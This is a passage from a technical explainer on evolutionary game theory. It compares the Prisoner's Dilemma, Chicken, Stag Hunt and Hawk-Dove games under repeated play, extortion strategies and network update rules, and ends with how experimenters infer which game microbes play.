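Greed falls as w rises, because a defector gets T only in the first round, and it reaches zero at w = (T − R)/(T − P). Fear shrinks but never changes sign. Above that value of w, the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore becomes a Stag Hunt and Chicken becomes Harmony. The threshold is 7/10 = 0.7 for the Prisoner's Dilemma example and 3/10 = 0.3 for the Chicken example.

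| w | Prisoner's Dilemma: greed, fear | Where the population ends up | Chicken: greed, fear | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4 | all defect | 3, −4 | 57% Tit-for-Tat |
| 0.2 | 5, 3.2 | all defect | 1, −3.2 | 76% Tit-for-Tat |
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | all defect | −2, −2 | all Tit-for-Tat |
| 0.8 | −1, 0.8 | all Tit-for-Tat from a start above 44% | −5, −0.8 | all Tit-for-Tat |
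| 0.9 | −2, 0.4 | all Tit-for-Tat from a start above 17% | −6, −0.4 | all Tit-for-Tat |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, longer games reduce the share of Tit-for-Tat players needed at the start, but a few of them can never spread among defectors if players meet at random. Ale and colleagues get the same payoffs by instead treating w as the probability that a player knows the partner's strategy. They show that reciprocity and a tendency to meet one's own type work well together. With the big drift, Tit-for-Tat players who expect ten rounds (w = 0.9) can invade a population of defectors if they meet their own type with a probability of 0.12, whereas unconditional cooperators need 0.57.

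#### Why Tit-for-Tat does worse in Chicken than the table suggests

The table leaves out players who always cooperate. In Chicken, they do better than Tit-for-Tat against a player who always defects. At w = 0.8, a player who keeps digging averages 4, while a Tit-for-Tat player, who stops digging after the first round, averages 0.8. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the averages are −4 and −0.8, so retaliation reduces the loss.

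When a population in Chicken has already settled at its ordinary mixture of 4/7 unconditional cooperators and 3/7 defectors, everyone earns 5.71. A rare Tit-for-Tat player earns 7 against the cooperators and 0.8 against the defectors, an average of 4.34, and dies out. The same holds for every w above 0, because Tit-for-Tat earns the same as the cooperators against other cooperators and less than they do against defectors. Tit-for-Tat can therefore keep defectors out of Chicken when the whole population already plays it, but a few Tit-for-Tat players cannot take over a population that has settled at this mixture.

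Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 simulations included a strategy of this kind, Retaliator, which fights like a Mouse until its opponent attacks and then fights back. In the simpler Hawk-Dove game, a Retaliator gets R against Doves and other Retaliators. When it meets a Hawk, both get P. If a territory is worth 4 and an injury lowers a player's payoff by 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A few Retaliators can then spread among Hawks, because they do as well as a Hawk against Hawks and better against each other. If an injury lowers the payoff by 12, the game is Chicken, and at equilibrium a third of the population are Hawks and the average payoff is 1.33. A rare Retaliator averages 0 in that population because it fights back against Hawks, while a Dove would run.

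Once Retaliators have taken over a population, they are safer in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Doves earn the same as Retaliators when there are no Hawks, so the share of Doves can drift up until Hawks can invade. With an injury cost of 2, Hawks can invade once Doves exceed a third of the population. With a cost of 12, Doves must exceed three quarters, because a Hawk does much worse against a Retaliator.

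#### Defecting once and making amends

A player can also do better against Tit-for-Tat than by defecting constantly. The player defects once, digs alone for one round, and then returns to mutual cooperation. This replaces two rounds of R with a T followed by an S. T + S equals 2R in both examples, as in every snowdrift game, so the player loses nothing in total and gets the larger payoff first, which is an advantage whenever the game might end before the second round. Two Tit-for-Tat players are therefore not quite in equilibrium in either example at any w below 1, and the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3 apply only to constant defection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where 2R exceeds T + S, Tit-for-Tat deters this strategy too if w is high enough. In a donation game, it deters both kinds of exploitation once w reaches c/b.

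### Making the offender yield

A sterner strategy is to stop cooperating for good after the first defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that threat is credible, because if both players expect constant defection, neither gains by cooperating. It deters a first defection if

(1 − w)T + wP ≤ R

which again gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.7 at the big drift. No punishment could work at a lower w, since an offender can always get at least P by defecting.

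In Chicken the same threat isn't credible, because a player who expects the other to defect forever would rather give way and get 4 a round than keep punishing and get 0.

But Chicken offers another punishment, in which the offender does the yielding. After Ann's first defection, she cooperates in every later round and Bob defects. This is one of the lopsided equilibria of Chicken, so neither of them wants to depart from it. The threat deters a first defection if

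(1 − w)T + wS ≤ R

or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − S), which is 3/6 = 0.5 in the example. Again no equilibrium can do better, because a player in Chicken can always get at least S by giving way. Steady cooperation in Chicken therefore needs a w of 0.5, not the 0.3 that makes Tit-for-Tat proof against constant defection. The punishment need not last forever. If the offender yields for two rounds and both then go back to cooperating, the threshold is 0.62. One round of yielding is never enough, for the reason that Tit-for-Tat fails.

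In a snowdrift game where getting home is worth 10, the required w is 0.5 for every digging cost c below 10, where the game is Chicken. Above 10 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the required w is c/20, which climbs to 1 as c approaches 20. A higher digging cost there requires a longer future. In Chicken, a lower digging cost doesn't reduce the required w, because it makes defection less tempting but also makes yielding less of a punishment.

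A weakness of the Chicken punishment is that the punisher profits from it, so each player has a reason to claim that the other defected first. The punishment works only if both agree on who did, much as the animals in Maynard Smith and Parker's contests had to agree on which of them arrived first.

### Taking turns

Players can also share the work by alternating between Chicken's two lopsided equilibria. For example, Ann digs at the first drift while Bob sits in the car, Bob digs at the second while Ann sits, and so on. In Chicken this arrangement needs no threat, because neither player would gain by changing move in any round, even if they are unlikely to meet again.

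At the big drift the person digging loses 4 and would rather stay in the car, so a threat is necessary. If either player's failure to take a turn leads to constant defection, digging now is worthwhile if

(S + wT)/(1 + w) ≥ P

that is, if w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P), which is 0.4. Digging together every time needs a w of 0.7. Sharing the work leaves both players with a greed of 7 to resist in every round. Under turn-taking the one in the car is already getting T, so the only temptation left is a fear of 4. If w is 0.5, the players can't sustain joint digging but can take turns, with average payoffs of 0.67 for the one who starts and 5.33 for the other. The lopsidedness fades as w rises, and at 0.9 the averages are 2.63 and 3.37.

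When T + S exceeds 2R, taking turns also gives a higher average payoff than steady cooperation. In Maynard Smith and Price's game between Hawk and Mouse, two animals that met repeatedly and took turns as the Hawk would average nearly 50 per contest, against 29 for two Mice. They would have to settle who goes first, since each would prefer to start as the Hawk. With the payoffs common in the literature, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, turn-taking averages only 2.5, while steady cooperation gives 3.

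This difference matters when players make mistakes. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by accident, each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another accident. In a snowdrift game they lose nothing by alternating, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 their average payoff falls by a sixth.

### Players who make mistakes

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated error-prone players in both games. Each player was a small neural network that used both players' payoffs from the previous round to set its probability of cooperating. Because this probability was never exactly 0 or 1, players sometimes made the wrong move, and those whose behaviour depended on the partner made these mistakes more often. In each generation, fifty networks all played each other, reproduced in proportion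 to their payoffs and mutated. Each simulation lasted 50,000 generations, and there were ten simulations for each game.

Strategies resembling Tit-for-Tat appeared in both games, often in a forgiving form that retaliated only after two or more defections. So did strategies resembling Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that move earned a high payoff and otherwise switches. Cooperation rose and fell in cycles as conditional strategies drove out defectors, unconditional cooperators then spread, and defectors or meaner conditional strategies came back to exploit them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation then fell towards zero, while in the snowdrift game it fell only towards the level of the one-shot equilibrium, which was 23% in the simulation.

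McNally and colleagues measured a network's intelligence by its number of nodes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more nodes were associated with less cooperation on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was positive but negligible (0.009). Larger networks also had wider swings in cooperation in both games.

The payoffs limit how much of this can be attributed to the difference between the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had T = 7, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1, so Tit-for-Tat resists constant defection once w exceeds 0.2. The snowdrift game had T = 8, R = 5, S = 2 and P = 1, so its threshold is 0.43. The thresholds are in the reverse order from the drift examples because greed was only 1 in the simulated Prisoner's Dilemma and 3 in the snowdrift game. The simulation therefore compares an unusually mild Prisoner's Dilemma with a rather tempting game of Chicken. Its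 snowdrift game also has T + S = 2R, so alternating players earned as much as cooperating ones, although the paper describes mutual cooperation as giving the highest total.

### Extortion, or the Chicken game inside a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt when the players choose between Tit-for-Tat and constant defection, and it becomes Chicken with another pair of strategies. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. A player using an extortionate strategy does this to ensure that their gain over mutual defection is a set multiple of the other player's.

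The strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an extortioner can choose these probabilities to aim for three times the partner's gain.

| Outcome of the last round for the extortioner | Probability of cooperating next | Change in that probability |
|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperated) | 11/13 | −4/26 |
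| S (only the extortioner cooperated) | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| T (only the partner cooperated) | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| P (both defected) | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares the new probability with what the extortioner just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row it equals (own payoff − 3 × partner's payoff + 2)/26. The proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, turns on the fact that such changes must average out to zero over a long game, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. So the payoffs must satisfy own − 3 × partner's + 2 = 0, which is the same as

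own payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73, and the partner averages 7 × 3/11 = 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. Two extortioners end up defecting forever, since neither cooperates after mutual defection, and each gets 1 per round.

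| | Other always cooperates | Other extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 1.91 |
| **Extort** | 3.73 | 1 |

Here T = 3.73, R = 3, S = 1.91 and P = 1, so the choice between extortion and unconditional cooperation is a game of Chicken. In a single round, cooperating with a defector scores 0 and defecting scores 1. The extortioner reverses that ranking by cooperating often enough that cooperating with it scores more than defecting. In a population of only these two types, 5 in 9 players cooperate unconditionally and everyone averages 2.52. In a donation game with extortion factor χ, the ratio of extortioners to cooperators is c(χ − 1) to b + c, so a higher χ leads to a larger share of extortioners.

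#### Extortioners in larger company

The mixture isn't stable once players can use other strategies. A constant defector who enters it averages 3.22 and spreads. Hilbe and colleagues write that Tit-for-Tat can also invade such a mixture, but their definitions imply otherwise. Tit-for-Tat and an extortioner end up defecting against each other, so a Tit-for-Tat player in the example averages 2.11, less than the 2.52 of everyone else. As in ordinary Chicken, it fails because it won't give way.

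To see whether extortion could last, Hilbe and colleagues simulated finite populations in which players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. One strategy was Win-Stay-Lose-Shift (Pavlov), which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. With only constant defection and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift available, the population could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Adding extortioners helped it escape, because they do as well as defectors in a population of defectors and so can drift upwards in number. Once defectors are rare, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift takes over. Extortioners were never the most common type. When players could choose any strategy that looks back one round, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten, where lowering a rival's payoff is nearly as useful as raising one's own. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and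 Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) likewise found that extortioners in large populations are a passing stage between selfish strategies and "compliant" ones, which never earn more than their partners.

Extortion lasts longer if the two players come from separate populations. Within one population, successful extortioners soon meet each other and earn only P. Hosts that extort their symbionts (organisms living inside them) never play other hosts. The pair can then settle into an unequal equilibrium, as in Chicken between players with distinct roles. Hilbe and colleagues found that this happens if the hosts evolve more slowly than the symbionts, and in one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the gains. Slower evolution helps the hosts because always defecting would earn them even more against symbionts that always cooperate, so fast-evolving hosts would switch to it and lose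 that cooperation.

Human partners don't always yield either. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), extortioners earned more than each person they played against but less than generous players did. Participants withheld full cooperation, which lowered their own payoffs but lowered the extortioners' payoffs more. In the matrix above, a partner who defects forever loses 0.91 and reduces the extortioner's payoff by 2.73. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies that make such resistance worthwhile. Against them, an extortioner that adjusts its strategy to maximise its own payoff ends up offering a fair split.

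#### Enforcing payoffs in repeated Hawk-Dove

Press and Dyson's method doesn't require a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) work out which payoff relations one player can impose when the game may end after any round. They prove that if any strategy can enforce a relation, so can a strategy that looks back only one round, provided it keeps track of the probabilities it used as well as the moves. Their conditions also give the lowest continuation probability at which a relation can be enforced, which is 9/13, or about 0.69, for the three-to-one extortion above.

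They apply the same conditions to Hawk-Dove with a territory worth 2 and an injury cost of 4, so that T = 2, R = 1, S = 0 and P = −1. A player can make their own gain over mutual defection twice the partner's if w is at least 0.6. Extortion at a factor above 3 is impossible, however long the game lasts, because the partner can always play Dove and gain at least S − P = 1, while the extortioner can gain at most T − P = 3. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such ceiling, because a player who always cooperates there may get less than P.

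A player in this Hawk-Dove game can reach the ceiling by always playing Hawk, with no need for a conditional strategy. When the partner plays Dove, the partner gains 1 over the mutual-Hawk payoff and the constant Hawk gains 3. When the partner plays Hawk, neither gains anything. Constant defection in Chicken is therefore extortion, with a factor of (T − P)/(S − P), and it works even in a single round.

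Equal payoffs are harder to enforce. Tit-for-Tat enforces them in an endless game, but Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy can do so in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma if the game might stop. A constant defector gets T − S more than Tit-for-Tat in the first round, which averages to a lead of (1 − w)(T − S) per round over the whole game. At w = 0.8, that lead is 2.8 at the big drift and 1.2 in the Chicken example.

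## Playing only with neighbours

Replying to a partner takes some memory, but a microbe or a plant can face the same few individuals repeatedly because neither it nor its offspring move far. Models of such populations place each player at a site on a lattice (a regular grid) or a node in a network, where it plays only its neighbours. Each player uses one fixed move and collects payoffs from all its neighbours, and successful moves then spread to nearby sites.

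When individuals play only with their neighbours, the payoffs in a single encounter stay the same. But a population playing Chicken can then behave like a well-mixed population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the reverse can also happen.

### Who replaces whom

A modeller has to choose an update rule, which determines who reproduces or gets imitated and who gives way. These are the common ones.

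| Update rule | What happens at each step |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | A player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour |
| Death-birth | A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness |
| Imitation | A random player keeps its move or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness |
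| Pairwise comparison | A random player looks at one random neighbour and is more likely to copy it the better that neighbour is doing |
| Replicator rule | As in pairwise comparison, but the player copies only neighbours that earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference |
| Copy the best | Each player copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours |

All these rules let moves with higher payoffs spread. The differences between them are mostly minor in a large well-mixed population, but on a network they can determine which game the population appears to be playing.

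### How neighbours change the effective payoffs

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, studied large networks in which everyone has k neighbours, with k at least 3. They assumed weak selection, which means that the game has only a small influence on reproduction. They found that such a population changes like a well-mixed one in which S is higher by some amount H and T is lower by the same amount, while R and P keep their values. The amount depends on the update rule:

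birth-death: H = (R + S − T − P) / (k − 2)  
death-birth: H = ((k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P) / ((k + 1)(k − 2))

H is the same under pairwise comparison as under birth-death, and its value under imitation falls between those for birth-death and death-birth. As k grows, H approaches zero and the network behaves increasingly like a well-mixed population.

Counting neighbours explains the birth-death formula. Under this rule the share of cooperators changes only when a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and one replaces the other, so the comparison that matters is between two such players. They play each other, which gives the cooperator S and the defector T. Because offspring settle next to their parents, one of each player's other neighbours is, on average, of the player's own type, which gives the cooperator R and the defector P. The remaining k − 2 neighbours are like a random sample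 of the population. If f_C and f_D are the average payoffs in a well-mixed population, the totals are

cooperator: S + R + (k − 2) f_C  
defector: T + P + (k − 2) f_D

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by k − 2 gives f_C − f_D + H. Adding H to S and subtracting it from T has the same effect on the replicator equation. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) finds a similar principle for games in larger groups, where a move spreads if a player using it expects to earn more than their neighbours.

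Under death-birth, the rivals compete for a site between them and usually aren't neighbours, so, as Hauert points out, a cooperator no longer adds to the payoff of the defector it has to beat. In the formula, T − S counts only 1/(k + 1) as much as under birth-death.

The calculation ignores closed loops, such as two neighbours who share a third, so it is more accurate for networks with random links than for a lattice with many triangles.

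In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator needs only S > P to spread. On a network, rare cooperators cluster, so R and T matter as well. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* uses the same equation to derive a condition for evolutionary stability on networks. Defection meets this condition when fear is greater than H.

### From Chicken to the Prisoner's Dilemma and back

Suppose every player has four neighbours, getting home is worth b = 10 and clearing the drift takes effort c = 9. The payoffs are then T = 10, R = 5.5, S = 1 and P = 0, which make the game Chicken. Under birth-death updating, H is (5.5 + 1 − 10)/2 = −1.75. Adding H to S gives −0.75, and subtracting it from T gives 11.75. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the cooperators die out.

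If clearing the drift costs 11, then T = 10, R = 4.5, P = 0 and S = −1, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under death-birth updating, H is (5 × 4.5 − 1 − 10)/10 = 1.15. Adding H to S gives 0.15, and subtracting it from T gives 8.85. With these payoffs the game is Chicken, though it sustains only a few cooperators.

| Digging cost c | Cooperators, well-mixed | H, birth-death | Cooperators, birth-death | H, death-birth | Cooperators, death-birth |
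|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 3.5 | 100% | 4.3 | 100% |
| 6 | 57% | 0.5 | 64% | 2.9 | 99% |
| 8 | 33% | −1 | 17% | 2.2 | 70% |
| 9 | 18% | −1.75 | 0% | 1.85 | 52% |
| 11 | 0% | −3.25 | 0% | 1.15 | 3% |
| 14 | 0% | −5.5 | 0% | 0.1 | 0% |

In any snowdrift game, birth-death updating gives H = (b − 1.5c)/(k − 2), which is negative when c is more than two thirds of b. The game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when fear, c − b, exceeds H:

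(c − b)(k − 2) > b − 1.5c  
c(k − 0.5) > b(k − 1)  
c/b > (k − 1)/(k − 0.5)

Death-birth updating moves the border the other way, to c/b = (k + 1)/(k + 0.5).

| Neighbours k | Border under birth-death | Border in a well-mixed population | Border under death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c = 0.80b | c = b | c = 1.14b |
| 4 | c = 0.86b | c = b | c = 1.11b |
| 8 | c = 0.93b | c = b | c = 1.06b |

A biologist who measured the payoffs of single encounters and found c = 0.9b would classify the game as Chicken, but under birth-death updating with four neighbours, the population would evolve as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. H doesn't change the average payoff for a given share of cooperators, because it only shifts payoff between the members of a mixed pair, whose total T + S stays the same.

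Birth-death updating never lets cooperation survive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P, which makes H negative and raises both greed and fear. Death-birth updating can let it survive. It lowers greed and fear equally, so the smaller of the two reaches zero first, as it does when players care about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −3, fear is larger than greed. With three neighbours H is 1.25, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt in which cooperation spreads only if more than 87.5% of players cooperate at the start. In the donation game greed and fear are equal, so both disappear when b/c exceeds k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had already found this rule by another method in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006).

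This boost to cooperation is often too small to matter. For the drift that costs 14 to clear, H under death-birth is at most 0.25 for any number of neighbours, while fear is 4. Roca and colleagues scale payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0, and find that with eight neighbours a Prisoner's Dilemma still ends in full defection whenever greed and fear both exceed 1/7. This result is for death-birth, but they attribute it to imitation because they swap the labels of the two formulas.

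Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that death-birth and imitation updating always favour cooperators in the snowdrift game. The death-birth result depends on the two diggers sharing the cost, which keeps T − S below 2(R − P). In a Chicken game with T = 10, R = 1, S = 0.1 and P = 0, four neighbours and death-birth updating give H = −0.49. This lowers S to −0.39, which is below P, so this Chicken game too becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

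### A test that adds greed to fear

Researchers often want to know only which move does better overall. In *Strategy selection in structured populations* (2009), Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that under weak selection a single inequality answers this for a wide range of population structures. Cooperators are on average more common than defectors if

σR + S > T + σP

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. For large networks with rare mutations, it can be derived from H. Cooperators have the advantage in the adjusted game if R + (S + H) > (T − H) + P. Substituting the two formulas for H gives σ = 1 for birth-death updating, as in a large well-mixed population, and σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) for death-birth updating, which is 5/3 with four neighbours.

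Rearranging the inequality shows what it leaves out:

(σ − 1)(R − P) > greed + fear

The test depends on the sum of greed and fear, which can be the same in Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

| Game (T, R, S, P) | Greed | Fear | Sum | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (10, 7, 4, 0) | 3 | −4 | −1 | 57% cooperate |
| Stag Hunt (5, 7, −1, 0) | −2 | 1 | −1 | all cooperate from a start above 33% |
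| Harmony (6.5, 7, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | all cooperate |

For each of these games the test reduces to 7σ > 6, so it gives the same result for all three on any network. But in Chicken, "favoured" means that cooperators make up more than half of a lasting mixture. In the Stag Hunt, the population is nearly always uniform and occasionally switches by chance from one uniform state to the other, so the test identifies the state in which the population spends more time.

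The test also misses both conversions worked out above. At a digging cost of 9, birth-death updating turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the share of cooperators falls from 18% to zero. At a cost of 11, death-birth updating turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, and the share rises from zero to 3%. Cooperators are in the minority before and after each change, so the test always gives the same result, that defectors are favoured. To tell the games apart, one has to check greed and fear separately, after subtracting H from each.

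### Lattices that lower cooperation

Weak selection makes the mathematics manageable, but in most simulations payoffs affect reproduction or imitation much more strongly. After Nowak and May's simulations of the border case S = P, many researchers believed that spatial structure helps cooperation in general. Hauert and Doebeli challenged this in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004).

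*Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), an online tutorial to Hauert and Doebeli's paper, explains the set-up. Players occupy the sites of a lattice and have three, four, six or eight neighbours. When a site is updated, each neighbour that earned more than its occupant can take it over, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Hauert and Doebeli scaled the snowdrift payoffs to R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c). As the cost c rises from zero to b, r rises from 0 to 1, and the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 1 − r. For the Prisoner's Dilemma they used the donation game, scaled to T = 1 + r and S = −r.

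In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived on the lattice when r was small. In the snowdrift game, the lattice raised the share of cooperators only at low r. Over most of the range it reduced that share below 1 − r, and at high r it eliminated cooperators.

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, put numbers on these ranges, using the replicator rule and eight neighbours. Converted to a game in which getting home is worth 10, their results are:

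| Digging cost c | r | Effect of the lattice on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| below about 1.8 | below 0.1 | raises it to nearly 100% |
| about 1.8 to 8.75 | 0.1 to 0.78 | lowers it, often by more than 10 percentage points |
| 8.75 to 10 | above 0.78 | eliminates it |

The upper threshold comes from the fate of a single cooperator among defectors. It digs for all eight neighbours and earns 8(b − c), while each neighbour earns b from it and nothing from the other defectors. The cooperator can hold out if

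8(b − c) ≥ b, or c ≤ 7b/8

In a large well-mixed population, a lone cooperator needs only c < b to spread. On the lattice it competes only with the eight players it has helped, the same disadvantage that Schaffer found for a cooperator in a population of nine. In simulations, cooperators disappeared at the cost this calculation predicts, whatever the size of the initial cluster.

### The shapes of the clusters

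Fu and colleagues started each simulation with a small block of cooperators in a lattice of defectors. When cooperating meant giving up little, the block grew into one large connected cluster in both games. When it meant giving up more, the two games produced different patterns.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators broke up into separate compact clusters. A cooperator loses to every defector it touches, so it needs cooperating neighbours to compensate. When the cost of cooperating was close to the level at which cooperation collapses, about 15% of the benefit, clusters smaller than about 60 players could not survive. In the snowdrift game, cooperators formed thin branching filaments, and near the extinction threshold mostly clusters of one or two. In this game, a player does best by differing from its neighbours, so cooperators and defectors end up with long boundaries between them.

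To measure this, Fu and colleagues compared a cluster's internal links with its links to defectors:

g = (2 × links inside − links to defectors) / (2 × links inside + links to defectors)

With eight neighbours, g is −1 for a lone cooperator, about −0.5 for a long single row of cooperators and 0.71 for a solid ten-by-ten block. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, g stayed above 0.5, so cooperators had at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. In the snowdrift game, g turned negative at an r of about 0.32, which corresponds to a digging cost of about 4.8 when getting home is worth 10.

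Fu and colleagues correctly interpret a negative g as cooperators meeting each other less often than they meet defectors, and call this negative assortment. However, g would also be negative in a population placed at random if fewer than half of its members cooperated. With 30% cooperators, it would be −0.4. Showing that cooperators avoid each other requires a comparison with chance, which Hauert made in 2006. His players interacted in groups of five drawn from their neighbourhoods. He examined a case where half of a well-mixed population would cooperate, but only about a third did on the lattice. Groups with many cooperators were rarer than random grouping would produce, even after accounting for the smaller share of cooperators.

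Roca and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that clustering gives players more cooperating neighbours than the population share would suggest, and that since players settle when their own neighbourhood reaches the equilibrium mixture, the share in the whole population must be lower. This can't be true of every player at once, because if each has the same number of neighbours, the average neighbourhood contains exactly the population's share of cooperators. And if only cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than chance would give them, that by itself helps them, as it does among relatives.

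Playing only with neighbours can lower cooperation even when cooperators don't form filaments. Under weak selection, cooperators always have slightly more cooperating neighbours than they would by chance, but birth-death updating still lowers cooperation once c exceeds two thirds of b, because cooperators compete with the neighbours they have just helped.

### Does the result survive a change of update rule?

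The EvoLudo tutorials describe the contrast between the two games as very robust because it holds for lattices with different numbers of neighbours and whether players update together or one at a time. In all these checks, however, players copy others in proportion to a payoff advantage.

Roca and colleagues varied the rule players use to update their strategies. They simulated 10,000 players on lattices and on random networks with the same number of neighbours, over the whole range of Chicken, Stag Hunt, Harmony and Prisoner's Dilemma games. With the replicator rule, they confirmed that the lattice lowers cooperation in Chicken. With a version of the imitation rule, the lattice had very little effect. When players copied the best, the lattice raised cooperation notably if they had six or eight neighbours.

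This resolves an old contradiction. Killingback and Doebeli reported in 1996 that a lattice reduces the share of Hawks, whereas Hauert and Doebeli later found that it reduces the share of Doves. The earlier study used copy-the-best and the later one the replicator rule. Sysi-Aho and colleagues let players choose the best reply to their neighbours' current moves and found the reverse of Hauert and Doebeli's pattern, with more cooperation where they had found less and vice versa.

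When the drift costs 9 to clear, the outcome depends on the update rule. On a lattice with eight neighbours, the replicator rule eliminates cooperators because the cost is above 8.75. Under copy-the-best, cooperators gain ground along a straight front, as in Nowak and May's game. A cooperator there earns 5 × 5.5 + 3 × 1 = 30.5, and a defector earns 3 × 10 = 30. Cooperators keep this lead at any cost below 10b/11, or about 9.1.

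Hauert compared three update rules in the same group game. The lattice reduced cooperation in a wide range of Chicken-like games under the replicator rule, a narrower range under birth-death, and almost none under death-birth. In one group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators would vanish from a well-mixed population. On the lattice, about a third of the players cooperated under the replicator rule, 18% under birth-death and 90% under death-birth.

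If players choose a probability of cooperating rather than a fixed move, the timing of updates can determine whether a lattice raises or lowers cooperation. In an EvoLudo example of the snowdrift game, a well-mixed population cooperates 30% of the time. On a lattice, the average falls to about 10% if everyone updates at once, but rises above 30% if players update one at a time. Roca and colleagues found that timing made little difference for players with fixed moves, except in some snowdrift games under the copy-the-best rule.

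The lattice also had a smaller effect on every game when Roca and colleagues weakened selection. This fits Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas, which for eight neighbours and pairwise comparison predict a loss of cooperation only at digging costs above 6.7. In Fu and colleagues' simulations with the replicator rule, the threshold was about 1.8.

#### Is there a break at the border?

Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary on Hauert and Doebeli's paper, place the change from compact to branching clusters at the point where the cost of digging equals the benefit. They call the game in which the cost exceeds the benefit the "blizzard game" and find the transition perplexing. Roca and colleagues object that the payoffs and equilibria change continuously across the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, so the behaviour of clusters should too. In their simulations,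 cooperation varied smoothly across the border as long as the update rule stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' results, which were similar on either side of the border, are consistent with this.

The apparent break comes from comparing games with very different payoffs. Hauert and Doebeli's Prisoner's Dilemma was the donation game, not a snowdrift game with a higher digging cost. With R = 1 and P = 0, greed and fear are both r in the donation game, while in the snowdrift game greed is r and fear is r − 1. When the cost of digging, c, equals the benefit, b, the snowdrift game has greed 1 and fear 0, whereas Fu and colleagues' cooperators survived only in donation games with greed and fear below about 0.18. Under their rule, cooperators in the snowdrift game are already gone at c = 0.875b, so no clusters are left to change shape at c = b.

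Part of the contrast also comes from the well-mixed baseline. A well-mixed population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperators, so a lattice can only increase cooperation or leave it unchanged. The snowdrift game keeps some cooperators even in a well-mixed population, so there a lattice can also reduce cooperation. Under the replicator rule, the lattice increases cooperation in both games when greed is small compared with R − P. The claim that space promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and inhibits it in Chicken is therefore accurate for the two families of payoffs and the kind of update rule that Hauert and Doebeli studied, but not for the two games in general.

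## Measuring which game microbes play

Biologists don't know the payoffs in advance, so they infer the game from which type outgrows the other. They use a test called invasion when rare, which relies on the fact that a rare cooperator in a well-mixed population spreads only if S exceeds P. The experimenter adds a few cooperators to a population of defectors and measures their share again some generations later. If the share has risen, the game may be Chicken, and if it has fallen, the game may be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

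Rare cooperators increase in both Chicken and Harmony and decline in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so a test with a few cooperators among defectors can't identify the game by itself. Adding a second test, with a few defectors among cooperators, separates the four games. Both tests measure relative fitness, here the defectors' growth divided by the cooperators'.

| Game | Relative fitness of rare defectors (T/R) | Relative fitness of common defectors (P/S) |
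|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 1 | above 1 |
| Chicken | above 1 | below 1 |
| Stag Hunt | below 1 | above 1 |
| Harmony | below 1 | below 1 |

Neither column compares R with P, so the experimenter also has to measure each type on its own to rule out Deadlock.

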